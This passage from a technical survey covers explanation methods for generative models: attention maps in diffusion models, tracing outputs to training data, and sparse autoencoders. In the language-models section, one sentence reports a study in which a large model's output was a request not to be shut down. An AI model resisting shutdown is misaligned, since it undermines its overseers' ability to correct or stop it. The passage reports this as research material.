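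The estimator and AttnLRP were almost equally accurate, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.71 between their scores and the measured effects of removing regions. Average attention reached 0.40, not far above the 0.31 for random scores. One weakness of the estimator is that it learned only from examples in which the model's final answer was correct, whereas people often want an attribution because an answer is wrong.

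### Linking words to regions of a picture

Text-to-image models use attention to connect the prompt to the picture. At each denoising step, a cross-attention head gives every location in the picture a set of weights over the words of the prompt. The weights for one word, such as "monkey", across all locations form a map of where the model uses that word.

In 2022, Raphael Tang and colleagues introduced DAAM, which enlarges these maps to the size of the picture and averages them over all heads and steps. The resulting heat map usually covers the object the word names. DAAM became a common tool for explaining Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model.

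Averaging attention maps over all steps hides how they change during generation. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) recorded the maps at each of 30 steps for 60 prompts, with the same 16 seeds for every prompt. The maps shifted most in the early steps and then settled. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take such maps as proof that a word caused a region of the image.

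In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) average the attention maps from only some of the heads. They counted how often each of the 128 heads in Stable Diffusion v1.4 responded more strongly to animal words than to words for 33 other concepts. They then generated 100 pictures of animals and compared the maps with outlines produced by a separate segmentation model. A location counts as part of the map if its attention is above a threshold. The score is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together.

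| Heads averaged | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The large gap between the most and least relevant heads is good evidence that heads specialise. The evidence that the method improves on DAAM is weaker. With 20 heads, the method did worse than DAAM at every threshold, and Park and colleagues chose 30 heads using the same animal benchmark on which they report the improvement.

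Selecting heads can also separate two meanings of a word. Given a prompt about a mouse and other office objects, the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The animal heads highlighted the animal, the electronics heads highlighted the computer mouse, and DAAM highlighted both.

#### Changing the word

Overlap with an outline tests whether a map looks right to a person. If the word "monkey" also caused jungle leaves to appear in the background, a map that included the leaves would be more faithful but score worse. A causal test would remove or replace the word, regenerate the picture with the same seed, and compare the map with the region that changed.

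*Prompt-to-Prompt* (2022), an image-editing method from Amir Hertz and colleagues, provides part of the causal evidence that attention maps affect where things appear. It replaces a word in the prompt, keeps the starting noise and copies the attention maps from the original picture into the new one. This largely preserves the layout, but it does not show that the map for one word covers everything that depends on that word.

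*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) removes words from editing instructions and measures how much the edited image changes. For the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", versions that kept "snowing" produced snowy scenes and versions without it did not. The method fits a linear model to the results of many such removals, much as ContextCite does for text. It gives each word one score for the whole image, so it cannot show which part of the image a word affected.

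*DiffEdit* (2022), by Guillaume Couairon and colleagues, locates the effect of changing words. It adds noise to a picture and has the model denoise it under two descriptions, such as "horse" and "zebra". The differences between the two predictions, averaged over several draws of noise, show which regions the change of words affects. DiffEdit uses these regions to decide which part of a picture to edit, but they could also be used to check an attention map for the same word. This check would cover the effect at only one level of noise, so a complete test would still require generating the whole picture twice.

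## Tracing an output to the training data

A model's output depends on its training data as well as the prompt, because the model learned how to respond to prompts from that data. To trace an output to the training data, researchers ask what the model would have produced if its developers had trained it without a particular example. The difference between that output and the actual one is the example's influence.

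The training image that most resembles an output may have had little influence on it. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) trained an image generator on 50,000 artworks. For one of its outputs, the closest training image by pixel comparison was an eighteenth-century painting by Thomas Jones, *View of Castel Gandolfo*. But when they removed all of Jones's work and generated the picture again from the same noise, it hardly changed. Resemblance was a better guide to influence when the training set had only 1,336 artworks. One output looked most like a fifteenth-century painting, *Man in Prayer*, and removing the work of Robert Campin, who may have painted it, changed the output considerably.

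A training example can also resemble the case being explained yet make the model less likely to get it right. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made the classifier less confident in the correct label for a test image of a 7.

### Estimating influence without retraining

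Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model trained on $n$ examples, $\theta_{-i}$ the parameters after training without example $z_i$, and $f$ the explained quantity, such as the model's loss on a generated picture. The leave-one-out influence of $z_i$ is

$$\Delta_i=f(\theta_{-i})-f(\theta)$$

Computing this for every example in a set of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang avoided them with influence functions, a technique from statistics. They calculate how the parameters would shift if one example counted very slightly less in training, and extrapolate from there to removing it completely:

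$$\Delta_i\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$$

The gradient on the right, $\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$, shows how the loss on $z_i$ changes with each parameter, and so the direction in which the example pulled the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse makes the shift in parameters larger in directions where moving them barely raises the loss on the other examples. The gradient on the left, $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$, converts this shift into a change in the explained quantity.

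Suppose a model has a single parameter and learns the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the squared distance to each. The trained parameter is 4. The gradient for the last number is $4-10=-6$ and $H$ is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the parameter by $-6/4=-1.5$. The true change is $-2$, because the other three numbers average 2. The prediction is too small because the formula divides by all four examples, although only three remain after the removal. With 1,000 examples, the error would be a tenth of a percent of the true change.

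For a simple digit classifier, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining. But the derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, and neither is true of deep networks. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) reports that influence estimates differ from real leave-one-out results, especially in deep networks. One explanation it cites is that the formula estimates roughly how the finished model would shift if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions, rather than how it would change if retrained without that example.

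#### Random projection

Size is another obstacle. For a network with 100 million parameters, every training example has a gradient of 100 million numbers, and the Hessian has $10^{16}$ entries. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, shrink both. Near the trained parameters, they treat the network as a linear model whose features are its gradients. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with only $k$ columns:

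$$\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z,\theta)$$

Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between vectors, which is what the comparison of gradients depends on. With $k=16{,}384$, a typical choice, the matrix to invert has about 268 million entries. For a classifier, the score of training example $z_i$ is

$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of $z_i$. An example whose correct label already has a high probability therefore gets a low score. TRAK averages the results over a few trained models. On an image classifier, it could match the accuracy of a method that trains thousands of models, while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

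Projecting to too few dimensions makes the scores less accurate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compared projections of different sizes. The method picked the correct top training example 68 percent of the time with 1,350 dimensions, but only 26 percent of the time with 450.

#### Forgetting the picture

Attribution by unlearning reverses the question. It makes the model forget the generated picture and then checks which training examples the model has become worse at reconstructing. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, first change the parameters so that the loss on the generated picture $\hat z$ goes up:

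$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n}F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(\hat z,\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which limits changes to parameters that matter for other images. A training example's score is the increase in its loss, $L(z_i,\theta')-L(z_i,\theta)$.

The influence formula suggests why this might work. If the explained quantity is the loss on the generated picture, swapping the picture and the training example in the formula gives the same number. So wherever the approximation holds, making the model forget the picture should raise the loss on a training example about as much as removing that example from training would raise the loss on the picture. One round of forgetting then replaces thousands of training runs, although the method still has to run the altered model on every training image.

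### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score to compare these methods. A researcher trains several models on random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and measures the quantity being explained in each model. The attribution method predicts each measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

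Here is an invented case with four retrained models:

| Model | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured quantity | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The ranks of B and C are each off by one, so the squared differences $d^2$ add up to 2, and the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

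where $m$ is the number of models. With only four models, random scores would do this well one time in six. Park and colleagues suggest using 100 to 500.

One objection is that adding up the scores of redundant examples, such as two near-identical photographs, fails just as it did for the two instructions to answer in French.

Another objection concerns the quantity being explained. For diffusion models, researchers usually measure the loss on the generated picture instead of generating the picture again. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* that the loss can change without a matching change in the picture.

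The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two attribution methods. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) compared D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models, with their own method, which does not use the model. Their method compares small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training images, based on a theory that diffusion models assemble pictures from such patches. On generated pictures from a small set of photographs, D-TRAK had the better datamodeling score, 0.19 against 0.16. But removing each method's top 1,000 images and retraining changed the pixels more for the patch method, with a median distance of 8.4 against 7.7. A measure of similarity in content very slightly favoured D-TRAK.

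### Retraining without the top-ranked examples

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, reject the datamodeling score and rely on retraining. Their method, MUCS, is a more careful form of unlearning. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the training data while raising the loss on the generated picture, and stops when that loss is close to what an untrained network would get. It then computes, for each training image,

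$$a_i=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{L'_{ij}-L_{ij}}{|L'_{ij}|+|L_{ij}|+\epsilon}$$

where $L_{ij}$ and $L'_{ij}$ are the losses on image $i$ before and after unlearning, $j$ runs over $J=100$ draws of noise, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing by the losses stops images that are always hard to reconstruct from dominating the ranking. Both models face the same noise, and this turned out to matter most. With separate noise for each, performance fell by 19 percent.

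The researchers trained a model on each of three datasets. The CIFAR-10 model, trained on tiny photographs, took no prompt. The ArtBench-10 model, trained on paintings, took a category as input, and the COCO model, trained on everyday photographs, took a caption. For each of 20 generated pictures, the researchers removed the 2 percent of training images that a method ranked highest, up to 40 percent of the data in all. They then retrained the model from scratch and generated the pictures again from the same seeds. They did this six times, for a total of 120 pictures per dataset.

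The results show how well the changes after targeted removal can be told apart from those after random removal, averaged over four measures of image similarity. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP features | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Similarity of DINO features | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
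| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Earlier unlearning method | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

CLIP and DINO are general-purpose image networks, so the first two rows measure only resemblance. DAS and D-TRAK both adapt influence functions to diffusion models. MUCS was also 1.5 to 2.9 times faster than the influence and unlearning methods, at 23 to 57 minutes per picture.

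The gains are convincing on the first two datasets. On COCO, MUCS was significantly better than its closest rival on only one of the four similarity measures, and on another it did worse than plain DINO similarity. The near-chance results for the earlier unlearning method are puzzling because Wang and colleagues found it among the best in their own retraining test. Part of the reason may be that the method selected many of the same training images for different pictures, with overlaps of 26 to 40 percent. The test therefore removed fewer images for it than for the other methods.

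A later method by Liu and colleagues beat MUCS on two of the three datasets. It estimates how removing a training image would change the model's denoising predictions around the generated picture, which relates more directly to what the model draws. In the same tests, it scored 0.889 on ArtBench-10 and 0.783 on COCO, compared with 0.850 and 0.738 for MUCS. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.835 and MUCS scored 0.870.

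### Do a few examples cause an image?

The retraining test depends on diffusion models generating surprisingly similar images from the same seeds, even after being retrained on only part of the data. Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40 percent of the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and gave it the same seeds as the original. On CIFAR-10, the structural similarity between the two models' images mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means identical. When MUCS chose the images to remove, the similarity ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9.

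This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few particular training images cause each picture. Removing a random 40 percent of the training set would remove a single indispensable image 40 percent of the time, and at least one of five indispensable images 92 percent of the time. Since most pictures barely changed, few of them can have had indispensable training images.

The targeted removals show that the data still matters. A generated picture probably depends on a group of similar training images, which a targeted cut removes and a random cut only thins out. On CIFAR-10, 2 percent of the data is 1,000 images, so the top of a ranking is better read as a sample from a large group than as a list of the images responsible. Serrà and colleagues chose 2 percent partly because it produced a clear effect, and their test does not show how many images were needed.

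Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that any single omission from the training data could cause in each generated picture. They built the generator as an ensemble, averaging the predictions of several diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an artist, they dropped every model trained on that artist's work. They gave each artist a different combination of models, so that dropping one artist's models never dropped all of another's. Twenty models allow 184,756 such combinations.

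This largest change shrank as the training set grew, across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images. The same happened when they omitted all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. Dropping models also makes the ensemble smaller, which could distort the result. They therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits and found the same trend.

Dai and Gifford's term "unattributable" includes outputs that change slightly when a training image is left out. In a version with only black and white pixels, where an exact match is possible, 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed identical whichever single image was left out, and the rest changed by a small amount. Commercial models train on up to a billion images, far beyond the range they tested. Dai and Gifford also note that such models reproduce a training image almost exactly about once in a million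 outputs, and that their own results do not rule out attribution to larger groups of images.

Dai and Gifford suggest that the cause is redundancy, since the features that matter are spread over many examples. As with the French instructions, a leave-one-out influence of zero does not show that an artist's work was useless to the model. They think developers might use such a result to deny having had access to a copyrighted work, but that would be a weak defence if the work was in the training set.

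A picture can also take different aspects from different training examples. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked it for a red triangle, which it had never seen. Their method compares the model's activations with and without a given aspect, such as the colour red. For about 91 percent of pictures, the top-ranked training image had the right colour or shape. This test measures matching rather than influence, but it shows why a single overall ranking can hide which image supplied each aspect.

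### Faster tracing and exact removal

Attribution that takes hours is of little use to a company that sells pictures for a few cents each. Wang and colleagues sped it up by training a fast network to imitate unlearning, a slower method. They generated 5,000 pictures and used unlearning to rank 10,000 similar training images for each. The network learned to place each picture close to its highly ranked training images, so attribution becomes a search for near neighbours.

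The search takes 18.7 milliseconds, which is roughly 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK (46.7 seconds) and 400,000 times faster than unlearning (2.28 hours). Generating the picture takes 21.5 seconds. In a retraining test on COCO, removing the top 500 images raised the loss on the generated picture by 5.28 thousandths, compared with 5.83 for the slow method and 3.51 for random removal. The fast version kept about three-quarters of the slow method's advantage over chance. Its effect on the picture itself was less clear, and its improvement over the same features before training was within the margin of error.

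Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model would have cost too much, so they could only check that the fast ranking agreed with the slow one. Nobody knows how well either ranking identifies the real causes at that scale. The fast network learns only the order of the images, so it cannot tell a picture with one dominant source from one with thousands of minor sources. Liu and colleagues also have a version of their method that takes milliseconds. They warn that attribution scores alone do not prove copying or a right to payment.

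#### Building a model whose sources can be removed

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, published in November, avoid estimation by designing the model for removal. They start with a fixed base model, $\theta_0$, and train a separate small add-on, $\Delta\theta_g$, on the data of each source $g$, such as one artist's portfolio. The finished model is

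$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_g w_g\,\Delta\theta_g$$

The weight $w_g$ depends on how relevant the source is to the prompt. Removing a source means deleting its add-on and recalculating the weights. The result is exactly the model that the developers would have built without that source, provided that three conditions hold:

1. The base model and all shared settings stay the same whichever sources are included.
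2. Each add-on depends only on its own source's data.
3. Generation uses only the add-ons of the sources that remain.

Developers can easily break the third condition by training a network on all the sources to choose the weights, because that network still carries traces of a source after its add-on is removed. Murata and colleagues instead compute the relevance $r_g$ to each part of the prompt separately for each source. A fixed rule then gives the source a weight of $r_g/(w_0+\sum_h r_h)$, where the constant $w_0$ reserves some weight for the base model. If two artists have relevances of 3 and 1, and $w_0$ is 1, their weights are 0.6 and 0.2. If the first artist withdraws, the second artist's weight rises to 0.5.

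They tested the design with nine synthetic sources: four invented artists and five invented characters. For each of seven versions, the output after all 72 removals matched that of a separately rebuilt model bit for bit. The best version drew the requested character in a suitable artist's style 64 percent of the time, compared with at most 26 percent for earlier designs that also allow exact removal.

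Even exact removal can miss a source's influence when another source is nearly identical. Murata and colleagues added a near-duplicate of a character's source and found that the character disappeared from the pictures only when they removed both copies. A payment scheme based on single removals would therefore give both contributors almost nothing. Exact removal does let a platform test combinations of sources with little computation. But the guarantee of exactness does not cover the data used to train the base model, and the method cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained on all the sources together.

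### Language models

Tracing is harder for large language models because their training sets contain trillions of tokens and retraining them for each question is too expensive. TRAK's original tests included a language model with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, the output was a request not to be shut down. The most influential training passages for a small model shared phrases with the output, while those for the largest model shared its themes, such as survival.

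Laura Ruis and colleagues found a similar contrast between kinds of question in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The most influential documents often contained the answer for factual questions but usually not for reasoning questions, where many demonstrated a method, such as a formula or a piece of code. These rankings are estimates from influence functions, whose accuracy for deep networks is uncertain.

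Text-matching tools look for shared wording instead. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches the full training data of the institute's open models and finds, within seconds, passages that match parts of a response word for word. A match proves that the wording was in the training data and shows where. If the passage is long and unusual, and the user did not supply it in the prompt, the model has very probably memorised it. A match for a common phrase is weak evidence of where the model learned it, since the phrase could have come from thousands of other documents. The institute warns against treating matched documents as causes of the response.

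The absence of a match is even weaker evidence about where an output came from. A tool that looks for identical wording will miss a paraphrase, a translation or a worked example with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found that worked examples of this kind influence models' reasoning. The tool also needs access to the training data.

Tyler Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text. A standard keyword search was better at finding passages that state a given fact, but their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to state it. They measured this by training the model for one more step on each passage. This test measures the effect of adding another copy of a passage, which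 can be large even when removing the original would change nothing.

Developers can also build tracing into a language model, as Guide Labs did by linking Steerling-8B's concepts to its training text. For models without built-in tracing, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how much it helps developers decide what to train on. According to the paper, attribution's special contribution is to explain why some data helps. Developers could check such explanations by changing the data for their next model and seeing whether it behaves as predicted.

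## Finding internal variables with a stable meaning

A model computes millions of numbers between the prompt and the output, and people can follow an explanation of that computation only if they know what some of the numbers mean. Researchers therefore look for internal variables that stand for concepts, such as trees, old age or legal language. To have a stable meaning, a variable must meet two conditions, even on new inputs. Its value must be high when the concept is present and low otherwise, and changing it must change the concept in the output without changing anything else. Many published labels are based only on evidence for the first condition.

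### Disentangled latent variables

One approach is to train a model so that its latent variables have meanings from the start. A representation is disentangled if each latent variable controls one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's size or its brightness. Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *beta-VAE* (2017). They added a single number, $\beta$, to the objective of an ordinary VAE:

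$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta(z\mid x)}\left[\log p_\phi(x\mid z)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the usual objective. The distance term is zero when the encoder's estimate is the plain Gaussian for every picture, so that $z$ carries no information. A larger $\beta$ penalises information in $z$ more heavily and pushes the latents towards independence, but it makes reconstructions blurrier. On photographs of faces, one latent controlled the rotation of the head and another controlled the smile.

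Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can guarantee such a result from unlabelled images alone. Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose a decoder draws an object from its size $s$ and brightness $b$, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

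$$u=\frac{s+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{b-s}{\sqrt2}$$

Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}(b)-\mathrm{Var}(s))/2=0$. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent, and $(u,v)$ has the same distribution as $(s,b)$. A second decoder could undo the rotation and then draw the object as before, producing the same images with the same probabilities. But raising $u$ by 1 raises both size and brightness by 0.71, and raising $v$ by 1 makes the object brighter and smaller. The images therefore give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over the other.

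The theorem shows that for two or more independent latents, infinitely many transformations mix every latent with every other and leave the distribution unchanged. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

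Beta-VAEs still find sensible axes fairly often. Michal Rolínek and colleagues (2019) traced this to a simplification in the encoder, which models uncertainty separately for each latent. This breaks the symmetry under rotation and tends to align the latents with the directions in which the data vary most. People may or may not have words for those directions.

#### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

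With further assumptions, the latents can become unique, apart from their order and scale. If the decoder is linear and the latents are independent and not Gaussian, a rotation that mixes them makes them dependent. For example, two independent latents spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. When the rotated variable $u$ is at its maximum, the other rotated variable, $v$, can only be 0. These assumptions are not enough for nonlinear decoders, because a nonlinear function can convert each latent into a Gaussian, rotate the pair and convert them back, which mixes the latents but keeps them independent.

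Extra information about the images helps identify the latents. Suppose half the photographs come from a studio and half from outdoors. Size has variance 1 in both groups, but brightness has variance 1 in the studio and 4 outdoors. The rotated variables are uncorrelated in the studio, but outdoors their covariance is $(4-1)/2=1.5$. A method that requires independent latents within each group would therefore reject the rotation. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions, enough groups of this kind identify the latents even when the decoder is nonlinear.

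Locatello and colleagues later used pairs of images that differ in only some factors. If two images differ only in brightness, only $b$ changes in the original latents, while both $u$ and $v$ change in the rotated ones. Labels provide the missing information most directly, as with the 33,732 named concepts in Steerling-8B.

### From labels to interventions in GANs

GAN researchers searched pretrained networks for units with a meaning. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), David Bau and colleagues studied generators of churches, kitchens and other scenes. Each unit in a layer produces a coarse map of values across the picture. The researchers enlarged this map, selected the region with the highest values and compared it with objects outlined by a separate segmentation network. They labeled a unit "tree" if its region usually overlapped with trees.

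The overlap showed only that the unit was active where trees appeared. To test whether such units caused the trees, Bau and colleagues set a group of them to zero and ran the rest of the generator. The trees disappeared from the church scenes, and the generator filled in the parts of the building behind them. Setting a group of door units to high values at one spot on a wall added a door whose size and style suited the building.

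The same intervention usually did nothing in the sky or on a tree, so the units caused a door to appear only where the surroundings allowed one. In conference rooms, people and curtains were easy to remove, but tables and chairs only shrank or thinned out. The interventions also typically needed about 20 units at once, so labeling any single unit "tree" overstated its effect.

Later work looked for meaningful directions in the space of the noise vector $z$, or latent, from which a GAN generates an image. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), Yujun Shen and colleagues generated many faces and used classifiers to score them for age, pose, smile, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they fitted a flat boundary between the latents of faces with and without it, and took the direction $n$ perpendicular to that boundary as the attribute's direction. Adding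 a multiple of $n$ to a face's latent made the face older or turned its head, depending on the attribute.

Some directions changed several attributes at once. Moving towards old age often put glasses on the face, probably because older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues reduced this by subtracting the overlap between the two directions:

$$n_{\text{age}}'=n_{\text{age}}-(n_{\text{age}}\cdot n_{\text{glasses}})\,n_{\text{glasses}}$$

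If the old-age and glasses directions both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5, each step towards old age also moves half a step towards glasses. Subtracting the glasses component from the old-age direction removes this movement but reduces progress towards old age from 1 to 0.75 per step. A person still has to decide which attributes to subtract, for example whether grey hair is a side effect, like the glasses, or part of looking old.

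### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons in language models often respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation has been superposition, a hypothesis that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2022. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning each feature a direction, which works because only a few features are active at a time.

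A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list of feature activations $z$, often 16 to 64 times as long, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as $\hat x=W^{\mathrm{dec}}z+b^{\mathrm{dec}}$, where each column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

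$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Developers usually fix the length of each direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making $z$ tiny and the directions long. Newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features.

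Sparsity is the extra assumption that disentanglement needed. Suppose an activation has length 3 and points along one true feature. If the SAE has learned that direction, the penalty is $3\lambda$. If it has instead learned two directions, 45 degrees to either side, each must have a coefficient of about 2.12, and the penalty is $4.24\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower when the SAE learns the true direction, as long as the true features are rare and mostly separate.

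The same preference for fewer active features causes trouble when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues found that a feature for words beginning with S failed to fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" also encoded its first letter, and training favors one active feature over two. The label "begins with S" was right most of the time, but nobody could have predicted the exceptions from it.

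Anthropic researchers applied SAEs to a one-layer language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text describing itself as the bridge. Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model, in 2024. They found that features in one block of layers mostly affected a picture's composition, while features in other blocks affected local detail or colour and style.

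A feature's effect in a diffusion model can also depend on the denoising step at which someone intervenes. Berk Tinaz and colleagues (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion, interventions on features could rearrange a picture in the early steps, could still change its style in the middle steps, and altered only fine texture near the end. A feature for a composition may therefore be active throughout denoising but control the composition only at the start.

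### How features get their labels

An SAE for a large model has too many features for people to label, so language models do it. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method for neurons in 2023, and Korznikov and colleagues used a typical later version. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages in which it was most active, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short label describing what they had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the label and 100 new passages, 50 of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The label's score was the share of correct predictions.

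A label that is too broad can still score well on this test. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "tenant", and its label is "legal text". All 50 activating passages are legal, so the label gets them right. If one of the 50 random passages is also legal, the label gets only that one wrong and scores 99 percent, even though it would wrongly predict that the feature fires on nearly every other contract or court ruling. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that a low score may also be misleading, because it may reflect a poor description rather than an unintelligible feature.

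### Do sparse autoencoders beat random ones?

If label scores measure what a model has learned, they should fall sharply when it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A Llama model wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE.

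In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which lowered the scores to near chance.

This is probably because language is already sparse. A rare word appears in few passages, and a random network still gives it a recognisable activation, so an SAE can find a feature for it and a language model can label it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature and found a difference that the label scores did not reflect. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

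Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model (mostly Google's Gemma 2 2B) unchanged and fixed part of the SAE at random values. In one version, the feature directions were random and only the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the encoder weights were random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random directions | Random encoder |
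|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The detection test picks the best single feature for each concept, such as a language or a news topic. Guessing scores 0.50, but with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The editing test replaces feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

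Fully random parts clearly hurt reconstruction and editing. They also hurt the labels. Only about 30 percent of the features with a random encoder had label scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The paper's closest matches to the trained SAE mostly come from a third version, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version reconstructed 0.79 of the variance, averaged 0.88 on labels and reached 0.78 on editing.

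A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still learn a considerable amount. It can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The third version is therefore better described as partly trained, and its good results don't show that random directions are enough.

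The paper's synthetic test is harder to rebut because the correct features were known. It used activations built from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four SAE designs reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used artificial features that were correlated and hierarchical, as real concepts probably are, and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features.

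#### Replies from defenders

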